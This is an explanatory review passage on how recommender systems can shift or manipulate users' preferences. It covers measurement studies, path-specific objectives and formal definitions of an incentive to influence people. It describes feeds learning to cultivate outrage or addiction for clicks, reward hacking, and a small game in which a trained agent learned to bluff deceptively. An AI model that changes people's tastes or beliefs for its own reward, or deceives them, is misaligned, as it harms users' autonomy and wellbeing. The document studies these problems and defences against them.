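The proposal has no experiments, and it leaves the baseline, the budget and the measure of preferences open. Kanwal and Tran think the right baseline depends on the setting. For educational software, it might be a human tutor. They warn that a no-intervention baseline suits cases of manipulation but not cases such as addiction, where letting people's preferences develop as they would have anyway may be harmful.

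*Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives* (Livella, Bolis and colleagues, 2026) avoids estimating preferences. Its recommender consists of two bandits. One gains a point when the user accepts a recommendation and loses one when the user rejects it. The other gains a point when the user avoids content and loses one when the user stays too long. In paired training, both update after every interaction.

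The researchers tested this on simulated users whose decisions combined habit with planning, running 200 simulations of 100,000 steps for each type of user. When both bandits maximised engagement, most of the users for whom most content was addictive became compulsive. Giving one bandit the opposite goal reduced compulsive behaviour, but many users eventually left the platform. Paired training led to more stable, moderate use, and Livella and colleagues report that it did not sacrifice engagement.

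This approach needs no baseline or choice model, because a platform can observe how long people stay, but designers have to decide how long is too long. The approach also addresses compulsive use rather than preference shifts themselves, so a feed could still change what people want over many short sessions.

### Counting a profitable change as manipulation

Zhu, Qin and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding or Manipulation*, built a test that uses users' initial preferences as the baseline. They define a recommender as having manipulated a user if the user's preferences change during the interaction and the change brings the platform more revenue, such as clicks or purchases. The definition applies regardless of whether anyone intended the change or whether the user welcomes it.

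The test first shows each simulated user every item on its own, to find the user's original favourites. It then lets a recommender interact with the users and compares its lists with lists ranked by initial preferences. Let C be the share of displayed items that users click on and F the share of clicks that go to original favourites, with C₀ and F₀ for the lists ranked by initial preferences. The manipulation score is e raised to the power of

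max{(F₀ − F)/(F₀ + F), 0} + max{(C − C₀)/(C₀ + C), 0}.

A score of 1 means no manipulation. The formula doesn't match the definition, because either term alone can raise the score. A recommender that merely performed poorly, getting fewer clicks both on favourites and overall, would still score above 1.

The definition also counts changes that seem beneficial. In one of the paper's simulations, users have limited time, and better documents use up less of it. A system that plans ahead gives up some clicks in the first nine rounds to move users towards topics with better documents, and gains more clicks later. The feed that creates a taste for outrage also gives up clicks to change what users like, but here users end up reading better material.

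Some of the paper's other results concern the order of a list rather than a change in lasting tastes. For example, a slow, cheap bus looks more attractive beside one that is slower and more expensive. Someone who chooses it for that reason may still have the same preferences as before.

For two of their four tests, Zhu and colleagues used simulated users that other researchers had fitted to real click records. One set of records came from a search engine and covered 35,000 queries. When a system ranked results by users' initial preferences, the simulated users clicked on 19.6% of the items, and 84% of their clicks went to original favourites. When the system chose the order that maximised clicks, they clicked on 23.2% of the items, and 55% of their clicks went to original favourites. With three trained recommenders, they clicked on 20.1% to 20.3% of the items, and 72% to 75% of their clicks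 went to original favourites.

None of those three recommenders planned ahead. Half of the records they learned from came from the system that maximised clicks, and recommenders generally scored as more manipulative when more of their data came from that system. A click predictor with no incentive to change users' preferences can therefore learn manipulative behaviour from the system it replaces.

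The other set of users came from records of NetEase's games. Preference shift here was how much each user's ranking of favourites changed over several rounds, from 0 (no change) to 1 (a completely different list). A reinforcement learner that maximised clicks produced a shift of 0.77, while a system that always ranked items by initial preferences produced 0.65. Most of the measured change therefore happened even when users got what they had originally liked, and maximising clicks added about 0.12.

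Even that smaller figure may not reflect changes in anyone's tastes. The simulated user is a program that predicts clicks from a person's past clicks. Suppose half of a platform's users like racing games, the other half like puzzles, and nobody ever changes. The program will predict an even split for a newcomer and mostly racing games for someone who has clicked on several. As a simulated newcomer's clicks accumulate, the predictions shift only because the program has more data. Zhu and colleagues conclude that recommenders can manipulate real users, but no real person took part in their experiments, which can't distinguish this effect from a change in tastes.

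### Estimates from real platforms

No published study appears to have applied the method of Carroll and colleagues to a real platform's records. Doing so would require long-term data on what people saw as well as what they picked. It would also require distinguishing users who have changed from users who have only revealed more about themselves. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* traces a version of this problem in economics to James Heckman's 1981 work and suggests a partial remedy. Platforms sometimes show people items to learn about them, and this roughly random variation can help researchers separate the influence of recommendations from existing tastes. The study used this variation to estimate a choice model for Netflix.

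Other work has addressed parts of this problem. Facebook (2021) described a mathematical model in which even a slight preference for one category can lead a recommender to show more and more of it, an effect its researchers called "preference amplification". The result comes from the model, not from measurements of Facebook's users. *A Statistical Framework for Learning Preferences from the Past* (2026) used real film data to estimate how strongly people prefer a genre given how often they chose it before, but left preferences that change over time to future work.

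*When Exposure Is Not Attention* (2026) included a record of what users said they liked, which most studies lack. Among 698 users of a news service, the category that a person clicked on most was one of their stated interests 77% of the time. But the number of categories that a person both stated and clicked on, divided by the number that appeared in either list, averaged only 0.23. Preferences inferred from clicks may therefore differ a lot from those that people report. The study recorded each person's stated interests only once, so it couldn't show whether those interests had changed.

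*An Offer you Cannot Refuse?* (Rystrøm, 2023) is the closest attempt to measure a trend on a commercial platform. Rystrøm applied a measure called Barrier-to-Exit to about 51 million Amazon book ratings from 1998 to 2018. The measure is meant to capture how much effort it takes users to show a recommender that their tastes have changed. For each user and category, such as thrillers, he multiplied each rating by how well the book fitted the category and added up the results for each period. He counted a change in preference when this total went from unusually high for that user to unusually low. The barrier is the sum of the totals in between.

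The barrier rose significantly over the 20 years, even after Rystrøm adjusted for how many books people rated. The data contain no recommendations, so the rise could have come from changes in Amazon's customers, its books or the way people rate them. A reader who rated ten thrillers on holiday and few afterwards could also count as having changed preference. Only 50,626 of about 15 million users met the criteria. All of them had changed preference at least once by this measure, so the sample leaves out anyone whom the recommendations had kept from changing at all.

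## Removing the incentive instead of penalising the shift, 2022

A penalty on preference shifts can give a recommender an incentive to keep its users' tastes from changing, for instance by hiding posts that might give them new interests. Carey (2024) notes in *Incentives and AI Safety in Causal Models* that such a penalty creates an instrumental control incentive on the opinions it is meant to protect.

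In 2022, Farquhar and colleagues proposed a system that gains nothing by either changing its users' preferences or keeping them the same. In *Reward hacking from a causal perspective*, Ward, Everitt and colleagues write that penalised systems "try not to influence" users, while systems without the incentive "don't try to influence" them.

### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues call a part of the world a delicate state if it is both subtle, meaning that it is hard to specify a reward for, and manipulable, meaning that deliberate action on it can easily do harm. A company can put a price on the bandwidth its videos use, but it would struggle to say which political beliefs its recommender should be rewarded for producing in users.

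A state can be subtle for several reasons. There may be no ethical ranking of its possible values, or designers may not trust themselves to write one down. A system might be able to disable the part of its software that would punish it. The law may forbid the obvious reward, such as rewarding a trading program for moving a market price. Or designers may deliberately leave the state out of the reward, much as judges apply the law without regard to its political consequences.

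Safety also requires what the paper calls stability. A state is stable if actions taken for other reasons are unlikely to harm it. The paper compares such a state to a puzzle box, which opens if someone presses the right spots but stays intact if someone fumbles with it or even uses it as a mallet. Similarly, some software makes people type a project's name before deleting the project, which prevents accidents but doesn't stop an attacker. The method suits states like these, which are rarely harmed by accident but would be harmed by a deliberate attempt.

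### The path-specific objective

The ordinary objective counts all the reward that follows from an action. A path-specific objective leaves out whatever the action earns by way of the delicate state. The score of an action a is

E[U(a, Z_ā)],

where U is the total reward, ā is a default action, and Z_ā is the delicate state as it would have been, from then on, if the system had taken the default. To compute the score for a feed whose users' tastes are delicate, one would:

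1. choose a default, such as showing a news report;
2. work out how the user's tastes would develop after the default;
3. work out how everything else would develop after the action under evaluation, while holding the tastes to the values from step 2;
4. add up the rewards.

The feed then takes the action with the highest score.

*Incentives from a causal perspective*, by Everitt, Fox and colleagues, explains this by imagining two copies of the system's decision. One affects the world only through the user's tastes, and the other affects it in every other way. A path-specific objective always sets the first copy to the default decision, so the system's real choice can't gain reward through the user's tastes.

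In a causal influence diagram, this means deleting every arrow into later tastes from the system's actions and from the rest of the world. The arrows from the rest of the world matter because a feed could otherwise change tastes indirectly, for example by keeping people on the site longer so that their tastes change more. Without either set of arrows, no path leads from the action through tastes to the reward, so by the rule Everitt and colleagues proved in 2021, the system has no incentive to change tastes. That rule covers a single decision, so Farquhar and colleagues evaluate one action at a time and assume a policy for the later ones.

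If the feed that chooses between news and outrage picks all ten posts in advance, with news as the default, ten outrage posts score 4.0 instead of the 7.0 clicks they would really earn. Ten news reports score 5.0, so the feed shows news. Unlike a system trained only for the next click, the feed could still plan ahead for effects that don't depend on changing users' tastes, such as whether users come back tomorrow.

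### Barging for ice cream

Farquhar and colleagues illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns a small reward if it takes the long way round and a large one if it takes the short way, but a person is standing on the short path, next to a river. The person's position is the delicate state.

| Action | Person on the path | Person in the river |
|---|---|---|
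| Take the long path | Reward 1; end | Reward 1; end |
| Take the short path | Nothing happens | Reward 10; end |
| Barge | Reward 0; the person falls in | Nothing happens |

An ordinary agent barges, takes the short path and earns 10. The path-specific agent scores every plan as if the person will stay on the short path whatever the agent does. Under that assumption, barging never clears the short path, so the agent takes the long path and earns 1.

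The path-specific agent's low reward is intended, since the reward leaves out the harm to the person. A designer could fix this problem by subtracting 11 points for barging. Under that corrected reward, the ordinary agent's behaviour scores −1 and the path-specific agent's scores 1. The method is for cases like political beliefs, where nobody knows how to write the correction.

The payoffs as printed leave a tie that the paper doesn't mention, because the agent also scores 1 if it barges and then takes the long path. Any penalty for delay would break the tie, and delay matters here because the ice cream is melting. But the objective itself removes the agent's reason to barge without giving it a reason not to.

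In a second version, the agent has a 10% chance of acting at random at each step, so it sometimes knocks the person into the river by accident. The short way is then open, and the agent takes it. Its average reward rises to 1.43, or 0.9 by the corrected measure. Farquhar and colleagues say people would want this in many cases, because the agent is making the best of a change it did not aim for.

It is less clearly desirable in a feed that chooses one post at a time. If a path-specific feed shows two outrage posts by accident, it then behaves like the myopic feed described earlier. It takes the user's new taste for outrage as given and shows more, which strengthens the taste even though the feed had no incentive to strengthen it.

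### Three ways to set the natural value

The method needs an estimate of how the delicate state would develop by default, and Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to get one.

- **Policy baseline:** simulate what would happen to the user's tastes under another recommender that the designers trust. The authors consider this the most principled choice, but it requires a good model of the whole system.
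- **State baseline:** use a rule for how tastes tend to change, without simulating a recommender.
- **Fixed state:** hold tastes at a recorded value, such as the one at the start. This works if designers can record that value and expect little change.

The estimate must not depend on the action under evaluation, or the incentive comes back.

The fixed state includes the frozen preference model proposed earlier. Under that proposal, a recommender is rewarded for the clicks predicted from a user's original tastes. A commenter on Armstrong and Gorman's *Counterfactual control incentives* (2021) pointed out that a company would have very little data if it learned such a model from only one post per user.

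A poor default can undo much of the benefit. If the feed that plans ten posts in advance had a random feed as its default, ten outrage posts would score 6.1, because a user shown random posts would also acquire some taste for outrage, while news would still score 5.0. The best plan would switch to outrage by the fourth post, and the real user would acquire the taste as a side effect. The default therefore has to be a recommender whose effects on people are acceptable, and a random feed may not meet that requirement.

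### Why experiments can't supply the score

The formula combines the user's tastes from a world where the system chose the default with everything else from a world where it chose something different. These two worlds never occur together, so an experiment can put a user in only one of them.

In an invented example, a platform shows each new user either video A or the default, video B. Half of all users would finish A, and half would finish B. Anyone who finishes the video subscribes to the channel and acquires a taste for politics. Later, the platform offers a political video that only subscribers with a taste for politics will click on.

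To score A, the platform needs the share of users who would subscribe after A and would have acquired the taste after B. That share is 50% if the users who would finish A are the same ones who would finish B, and zero if they are the opposite half. A randomised trial would find that half of each group finishes its video in either case, so no amount of data from such trials would show which case holds.

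The difficulty arises because finishing the video affects both whether the user subscribes, which the objective counts, and the user's taste, which it doesn't. Farquhar and colleagues cite a theorem by Avin, Shpitser and Pearl on when this happens, and conclude that experiments can identify these effects over a single step but not over several.

A simulation avoids the problem, because a programmer can run the same simulated user twice with the same random numbers. For real users, a company would need further assumptions. Carey suggests that a natural choice is the assumptions Carroll and colleagues used to infer hidden preferences from long records of choices. Farquhar and colleagues add that even an inaccurate estimate removes the incentive, as long as the estimate doesn't depend on the system's action. The recommendations may then suit people badly, but the system still can't raise its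 score by changing their preferences.

### The news simulation again

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on the news service that Krueger and colleagues simulated in 2020, where an outer loop replaces the worst recommenders with copies of the best every ten steps. They treated users' interests as delicate but allowed the recommenders to influence users' loyalty, reasoning that a service may win loyalty by serving people well. They ran the simulation with 100 random seeds, using 20 recommenders and 2,000 steps each time.

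The three versions changed only the score that the outer loop uses to compare recommenders. The fixed-state version scored each recommender as if users still had their initial interests. The policy baseline used the interests users would have had under random recommendations, and the state baseline used interests in which each user's preference for their favourite topic grew slightly at every step.

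All three versions slowed the drift in users' interests by similar amounts, with the policy baseline slightly ahead. Accuracy did not fall meaningfully, and training took less than 15% longer. Loyalty changed about as fast as before, which suggests that the method affected only what it was meant to affect.

Context swapping, the 2020 remedy that moves recommenders between groups of users, did worse. It reduced the drift at first by slowing learning, but it later made the recommenders more accurate, and the drift ended up larger than with no remedy. In Farquhar and colleagues' terms, context swapping is a flawed policy baseline. The recommenders eventually return to groups they have already influenced, and the groups grow apart over time.

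None of the versions stopped the drift, which even random recommendations cause in this simulation. Whether or not it gains by the change, an accurate recommender changes users faster because it keeps showing them the same favourite topics.

Farquhar and colleagues compared their versions with the unmodified system, context swapping and random recommendations, but not with recommenders trained without the outer loop. The outer loop reveals the incentive in this simulation, so switching it off would also have hidden the incentive again. The results therefore don't show whether correcting the loop's score works better than training without the loop.

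### Are political opinions stable?

Farquhar and colleagues conclude that removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the behaviour that remains is harmless. One bad example can prove that a state is unstable, but they know of no way to prove that a state is stable. They regard stability as a matter of degree.

They suggest that political opinions may be relatively stable, because most people can think critically and already face influences from many directions. This fits Bail's and Levy's experiments, which found small or no detectable changes in political views.

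However, researchers chose the content in those experiments, whereas a recommender picks what each person is most likely to click on, which is quite unlike trying a puzzle box at random. Farquhar and colleagues themselves raise the possibility that the content a user finds most interesting, given their current views, is also the content that would radicalise them. If so, a system that aimed only to interest this user would be just as likely to radicalise them as one that gained from doing so. Carey makes the same point about persuasive videos that people prefer to click on even before the videos have changed them.

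The condition seems more plausible for settled party loyalties than for views on an issue that is new to someone, when a feed may supply most of what they know about it. The condition also makes the method less necessary, because a system could gain less by manipulating opinions that withstand pressure from all sides. The method helps most with opinions that resist ordinary content but would change in response to a sequence of posts designed to change them, and nobody has measured how common such opinions are.

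Armstrong and Gorman found a related weakness. In their example, a mobile game picks opponents for new players and earns money when they buy items. Two swords are equally good, but one is flashier and costs more. A player who loses to someone with the flashy sword wrongly concludes that it is better, and buys it. If the game scores purchases by the player's original opinion of the swords, it gains nothing by misleading the player. But the player also learns about the game from the match, and the objective still counts purchases that result from this knowledge. Armstrong and Gorman argue that if what players learn is closely tied to how they rank the swords, the system can learn to behave as if it were manipulating the ranking.

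Carey concludes that the choice of method should depend on the worry. A path-specific objective suits the worry that a recommender will deliberately alter people's preferences, because it removes the incentive to do so and leaves people free to develop new interests. But if users are drifting into extremism because of what political activists upload, a recommender with no incentive either way will do nothing to stop it. A penalty on preference changes would be more suitable there, since it would reward the system for suppressing such content. Ward and colleagues also say that path-specific objectives don't prevent echo chambers. Adding a penalty might prevent them, but would bring back some of the incentive to control what people think.

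*Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* extends its objection to this method. A recipe site with a path-specific objective would have no incentive to change the tastes of the user who hates mushrooms but wishes he liked them.

### Later tests

The later work is mostly theoretical. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) proves that a system can intend an outcome, in the paper's formal sense, only if the outcome lies on a path from its decision to its reward. Cutting the path therefore removes the intention as well as the incentive.

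Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, tried the method on deception in two small games. In the first, a player who is strong 90% of the time chooses whether to defend or retreat, and an opponent who sees only this choice decides whether to attack. The player gets 2 points for not being attacked and 1 for defending when strong or retreating when weak. A weak player who retreats reveals their weakness and gets 1 point, while one who bluffs by defending gets 2. With ordinary training, the player learned to bluff. When the researchers removed the player's influence on the opponent's decision from the objective, the player learned to be honest.

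In the second game, the player knows a hidden number and can earn points only by influencing the opponent's guess at it. Usually both do best if the guess is right, but 10% of the time the player gains more from a particular wrong guess. With the influence removed, every policy scored the same, so the player learned nothing, not even to report the number truthfully. Shielding, an alternative that checks each new policy for deception and rejects deceptive ones, found the best honest policy in both games. But the check covered every possible situation, which is feasible only in tiny games.

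Some recommenders resemble the second game. A language-learning app, for instance, is meant to change what its users know, so a path-specific objective that treated their knowledge as delicate would not reward it for teaching them. An entertainment feed would have more left to optimise, because users can click on a post even if their tastes never change.

Nobody appears to have published a test of a path-specific objective on a recommender with real users. Farquhar and colleagues say such a test would require a causal graph of how the feed affects people, a way to observe their beliefs or preferences, and an ethical decision about which of these count as delicate.

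## Incentives in definitions of manipulation, 2023 onwards

A path-specific objective works only if designers first decide which parts of a person the recommender should not benefit from changing. Anyone who defines manipulation must make a similar decision, because people object to some kinds of influence and ask for others. In 2023, Carroll, Chan and colleagues examined how software could manipulate people without its designers intending it, using recommenders and language models as their two cases. In 2024, Carroll, Foote and colleagues mathematically defined an incentive to influence people and compared eight goals that designers might give a system whose users can change. Each goal either rewarded influence that people might reject or was so restrictive that it often left the system with nothing to do.

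### Incentives, intent, covertness and harm

Carroll, Chan and colleagues found that definitions of manipulation depend on four concepts:

- An incentive exists for a behaviour if the behaviour raises the system's reward, or lowers its error, during training.
- A system has intent if people can understand it as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. This does not imply that the system has a mind.
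- Covertness is the degree to which a person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them.
- Harm, on one account, means that the person is worse off than they would otherwise have been, so it needs a baseline like those for preference shifts.

In many definitions of manipulation between people, the manipulator gains something from the victim's response. The equivalent gain is easier to identify for software, because engineers choose what training rewards. But looking only at the reward can be misleading. A language model trained to imitate internet text has an objective that doesn't refer to anyone's beliefs, but if some of that text is manipulative, the model lowers its error by imitating it. Carroll, Chan and colleagues therefore look at the whole training set-up, including the data. A causal diagram of the language model's training would not show an instrumental control incentive,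 because readers' reactions don't affect the training error.

A system's incentive to influence people also depends on how easily it can do so. If it can change them easily, it will often gain by doing so, since its reward usually depends on what they do.

The paper distinguishes removing an incentive from hiding it. Designers could remove the incentive by preventing the system's actions from affecting people, or possibly by penalising influence heavily. They could hide it by training the system as if its outputs had no effect on certain parts of a user's state. In these terms, a path-specific objective hides the incentive, although Farquhar and colleagues describe it as removing it. A feed with such an objective would still get more real clicks by changing its users, but its score would not include those extra clicks.

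### Neither necessary nor sufficient

An incentive isn't sufficient for manipulation, because a system may never act on it. The system may have too little data or training, or it may learn another strategy that works fairly well. An incentive isn't necessary either. Carroll, Chan and colleagues point out that an untrained system with random settings could be highly manipulative by chance, though this is extremely unlikely. A more realistic example is the myopic feed that happens to show outrage. It changes its user's tastes even though its objective, the next click, doesn't reward the change.

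Carroll, Chan and colleagues still consider incentives crucial, mainly because engineers can change what training rewards, which may stop a system from learning to manipulate people. They also expect training incentives to cause a significant share of the manipulation that systems learn in practice, though they had no count of cases. Even one case would be hard to establish on a commercial platform, because outsiders can rarely get access to the system and the company would suffer if they found manipulation.

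Their evidence from real recommenders is indirect. Companies have had to lower the ranking of angry posts and clickbait, which suggests that their systems had learned to promote such posts. But people also produce more of whatever attracts attention, and a system can promote an angry post for the immediate click, without gaining from any change in the user.

Leaving intent out of a definition creates a different problem, because some accidents would count as manipulation. If manipulation required only an incentive, covertness and harm, a feed that sometimes picks posts at random would manipulate a user whenever a random choice happened to meet these conditions, even if the feed never repeated it. Requiring intent excludes such accidents, but researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Ashton, who co-wrote the paper, has proposed that a system intends a result if it has alternatives,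 can observe the result, foresees that its action will cause it, and benefits from it. Foresight is difficult to check in a recommender that has no explicit model of its users. Another approach is to test whether the system adapts when its actions start to affect people differently. If it adapts in a way that preserves its influence, the influence looks less like an accident.

Harm is the most contested of the four, and some researchers have avoided it by counting all intentional influence as manipulation. By that standard, a maths tutoring system that chooses the order of exercises would manipulate its students, because its purpose is to change what they believe. Yet students can consent to this influence, for instance by asking the system for help learning mathematics.

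### Bob and the conspiracy content

Ordinary reinforcement learning scores every action with a single reward function. Carroll, Foote and colleagues replace it with a family of reward functions, one for each cognitive state θ a person could be in, and call the resulting model a dynamic-reward Markov decision process. An action can change θ as well as the outside world. The same action can also score differently under different values of θ, so designers must decide which scores to count.

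They could instead treat θ as part of the system's state and write a single reward function that depends on it. But the most natural such function would score each action by the person's θ at the time, which is one answer to the question of whose preferences count.

In the example of Bob, the system can either show him conspiracy content or do nothing. The full scores are as follows.

| Bob's preferences at the time | Conspiracy content | Doing nothing |
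|---|---|---|
| Original | −100 | 10 |
| Converted | 100 | −100 |

One exposure converts Bob, and he returns to his original preferences if the system then does nothing. Over H steps, constant exposure earns

−100 + 100(H − 1),

while doing nothing earns 10H. Exposure therefore loses by −100 to 10 over one step and by 0 to 20 over two, but wins by 100 to 30 over three. Over ten steps it wins by 800 to 100. If the interaction never ended and the system discounted later rewards, converting Bob would pay once the discount factor exceeded 0.55.

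Ten exposures would score −1,000 under Bob's original preferences and 1,000 under his converted ones. Doing nothing would score −1,000 under the converted preferences. No policy is best under both sets of preferences. The paper calls such cases normatively ambiguous.

The paper concludes that adding up the scores gives a sensible answer only if scores from different versions of a person are comparable, which philosophers and economists dispute. One could defend the ordinary way of scoring by arguing that −100 must be too small if Bob really objects to his conversion. With a horizon of ten steps, a first score below −800 would prevent it. But the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and each version could keep changing his scores to outweigh the other's.

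### Two meanings of an incentive to influence

Carroll, Foote and colleagues assume that the system has a policy of inaction, and build three definitions on it:

1. The natural reward evolution is the probability distribution over the sequences of cognitive states, θ₀, θ₁ and so on, that the person could go through under inaction.
2. A policy influences the person if it produces a different distribution.
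3. An objective creates an incentive for influence if every optimal policy influences the person.

Without the system's influence, Bob would keep disliking conspiracy content. Inaction is the best policy over a horizon of one or two steps, but over three or more steps the only optimal policy makes him like it, so the incentive to influence him exists only at these longer horizons.

As printed, the sequence in the first definition ends with the person's state at the start of the last step. A system with a horizon of one step could then never influence anyone, which conflicts with the paper's clickbait example. The sequence must therefore also include the state after the last step.

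Under the causal-path definition, which Everitt and colleagues use for instrumental control incentives, a system has an incentive to influence a person if its effect on that person matters to its reward. Under the new definition, it has an incentive if the best policies change the person, even as a side effect. Carroll, Foote and colleagues give the example of a system whose reward depends only on acting as randomly as possible. If random actions happen to change people, the system has an incentive for influence under their definition, but no instrumental control incentive.

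They chose the broader definition because they doubt that side effects are usually harmless. The definition would cover the drift that remained in the news simulation after Farquhar and colleagues applied their method, if the best policies all cause such drift. But it also stretches the usual meaning of "incentive". Under this definition, a system rewarded only for accurate weather forecasts would have an incentive for influence because its forecasts change what people believe, even if those beliefs made no difference to its reward.

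The new definition is narrower in some cases. Suppose that a feed avoids clickbait to keep its users' trust, and that inaction means showing ordinary news. The best policy then leaves trust the same as inaction would, so the feed has no incentive for influence. But it has an instrumental control incentive on trust, because clickbait would reduce trust and therefore later clicks. The result depends on what counts as inaction for a feed that must always show something. The paper uses news as the baseline in this example and calls the choice somewhat arbitrary. If the baseline were clickbait, the feed that protects its users' trust would have an incentive for influence.

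### How the horizon matters

Earlier researchers disagreed about whether short horizons are safer. Krueger and colleagues recommended keeping systems myopic to avoid incentives for influence, as did Carroll, Chan and colleagues. But Everitt, Farquhar and their colleagues had given examples of such incentives in systems with a horizon of one step. In a 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender, Chen suggested that a longer horizon could remove some of these incentives. Carroll, Foote and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects of a longer horizon.

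A longer training horizon makes more kinds of influence possible. A recommender can't make someone addicted in one step, so a system trained over single steps can't learn a strategy that takes many steps.

A longer horizon can also make influence more worthwhile. Changing a person often means giving up reward at first, and the system then has more time to recover it, as in Bob's case.

Theorem 1 in the paper makes the second effect precise for a simple class of problems. In these problems, nothing is random and a person has two possible sets of preferences. The system can take a particular action that permanently changes the person from the first set to the second. If the average reward per step after the change can exceed the best average without it by some fixed margin, then every optimal policy changes the person when the horizon is long enough. This is because the margin is gained at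 every later step and eventually outweighs any one-time loss of reward from making the change.

Bob doesn't strictly meet these conditions, because he reverts when the exposure stops, but the same reasoning applies to him. After his conversion the system can earn 100 per step, compared with 10 if it leaves him alone. The theorem also uses undiscounted rewards. If a system discounts heavily enough, the later gains may not make up for the initial loss, however long the interaction lasts.

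The third effect works in the opposite direction, because a longer horizon can include later losses that a short one leaves out. The paper illustrates this with clickbait. In a simplified example with invented numbers, users click on an honest headline 50% of the time and on an overselling one 70% of the time. After being shown an overselling headline, whether or not they click on it, they trust the site less and click on only 20% of whatever it shows next. A system with a horizon of one step oversells, because 70% is more than 50%. Over two steps, overselling first gets an average of 0.9 clicks, while showing an honest headline and then an overselling one gets 1.2.

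That total of 1.2 comes from overselling at the second step, when the plan contains no later clicks to lose. So a system that makes a two-step plan and carries it out still ends with clickbait. A system that makes a new two-step plan before every recommendation never reaches the last step of a plan, so it always shows honest headlines. The paper therefore distinguishes the length of an interaction from how far ahead a system plans at each point within it.

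Because of these opposing effects, the same influence can become worthwhile as the horizon grows and then stop being so. In an example from the paper's appendix, doing nothing gives a reward of 1 per step. Influence gives a reward of −10 at each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7, falling by 1 each time. The system can't change the person within one step. Influence is worse than doing nothing with a horizon of 2 to 5, is the best policy from 6 to 15, and is worse than doing nothing again from 16.

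A real recommender could influence people in many ways, each with its own thresholds. If a company lengthens the horizon to get rid of clickbait, encouraging addiction might become profitable, and shortening the horizon again could bring the clickbait back.

### Eight objectives

Since no choice of horizon prevents all bad influence, Carroll, Foote and colleagues also considered which preferences to use when scoring each action. The table shows how a system optimizing each objective would treat Bob over a long interaction, if he starts with his original preferences.

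| Objective | How it scores actions | Effect on Bob | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each step | Converts him | Often rewards changing people |
| Final reward | By their preferences at the end | Converts him, even with a horizon of one | Ignores what they wanted before the change |
| Initial reward | By their preferences at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock people into old preferences, or even push them away from those preferences |
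| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences they would have had under inaction | Leaves him alone | Gives up on helping people improve on that course, and can still reward bad influence |
| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but allows only policies that keep preferences on their natural course | Leaves him alone | May leave the system little to do |
| Myopic reward | By current preferences, one step at a time | Leaves him alone | Can reward clickbait, and limits what the system can do |
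| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that designers consider correct | Depends on the set | Someone has to choose the set, and the system may still push people away from it |
| ParetoUD | Allows only policies at least as good as inaction by every set of preferences the person could have | Leaves him alone | Often allows nothing except inaction |

Reinforcement-learning recommenders generally use something like real-time reward, since users click according to their tastes at the time. Training chatbots on people's ratings is closer to final reward or myopic reward, depending on how one describes the training.

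Real-time reward can even favour influence that the person rejects both before and after the change. In one of the paper's examples, doing nothing scores 5 and influence scores 0 under the original preferences. Under the changed preferences, doing nothing scores 25 and influence scores 20, so the person prefers doing nothing in both cases. Over ten steps, doing nothing gives a total reward of 50. Influencing the person for nine steps and then stopping gives 185, because the changed person scores both actions higher.

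Scoring an assistant by people's initial preferences can still give it an incentive to change them, as an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. A man called Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it makes him unhappy. An assistant that maximises his initial preferences will push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he dislikes the life once he has it. Natural shifts reward gives the same result, because Derek would have kept his ambition without the assistant's influence.

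ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguously desirable") is the most cautious of the eight. Among the policies that pass its test, it picks one that no other can improve on for one set of preferences without doing worse by another. It can still allow some influence. In another example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The future cook and the future teacher disagree about which career is better, but both of them, and Taylor now, prefer either career to staying undecided. The system may therefore encourage either one.

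These tiny, invented examples prove that each objective can fail, but they don't show how often it would fail on a real service.

### The same numbers with a different story

The paper's strongest argument for leaving some questions to human judgement uses the example of Diana, who is tired and scrolling on the couch. An AI personal trainer can either nudge her to work out or do nothing. While she is tired, a nudge scores −100 and doing nothing scores 10. Once she is energised, a nudge scores 100 and doing nothing scores −100.

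These numbers are the same as Bob's, so any objective that depends only on them must treat the two cases alike. If it protects Bob from conspiracy theories, it also leaves Diana inactive. A designer could choose which preferences to privilege in each case, favouring those of the original Bob and the energised Diana. But that requires a judgement about conspiracy theories and exercise that the model doesn't contain. The judgement may also be wrong about Diana, who might have good reasons for wanting to be left alone.

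One could object that the model is merely incomplete, and that a fuller description of Bob and Diana would reveal the difference. Carroll, Foote and colleagues accept that their argument partly depends on this, but reply that in practice it would be very hard to learn everything morally relevant from people and express it as rewards.

The recommender case therefore supports including incentives in an account of manipulation, but it doesn't supply a complete definition. Working out whether a feed would get more clicks by changing its users' preferences doesn't require attributing motives to anyone. It also distinguishes a feed that drifts into showing outrage from one that gives up early clicks to reach that point.

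But a system can have an incentive to change its users whether or not the change is bad, and the definition based on inaction doesn't measure how large the incentive is. Under that definition, a feed that could gain one click a year by changing its users would have an incentive for influence, just like a feed that could double its clicks. The incentive would disappear if another policy did equally well without influencing anyone.

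Users could make some of these judgements themselves. Carroll, Chan and colleagues suggest that Facebook could ask people how much time they want to spend on it next month and use the answer. Companies may not want to act on that answer, however. A platform could also ask people afterwards whether they approve of how they have changed, but their approval may result from the change itself, as Bob's would after his conversion.

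### Later definitions of AI manipulation

Some later work on language models defines manipulation by its method rather than by what training rewards. El-Sayed and Brown (2024) list the four concepts among earlier attempts to characterise AI manipulation. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) builds on El-Sayed's framework and defines manipulation as influencing people's decisions by deliberately bypassing or weakening their ability to reason. This definition suits experiments in which researchers can read every message a chatbot sends. It is harder to apply to a feed, where each post may be accurate and the influence comes from which posts are selected. The word "deliberately" also raises the problem of intent again.

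The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding. This description combines covertness with something close to intent. The report also notes that researchers disagree about how to separate harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

*Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) presents a criterion from earlier work by the philosopher Michael Klenk that also doesn't require a wish to do harm. On this view, influence is manipulative if it is meant to be effective and is not explained by a wish to show people reasons. A recommender that selects posts because they hold attention meets this criterion, whether or not it would gain by changing anyone's tastes. The myopic feed would therefore count as manipulative from its first post, even while it showed only news.

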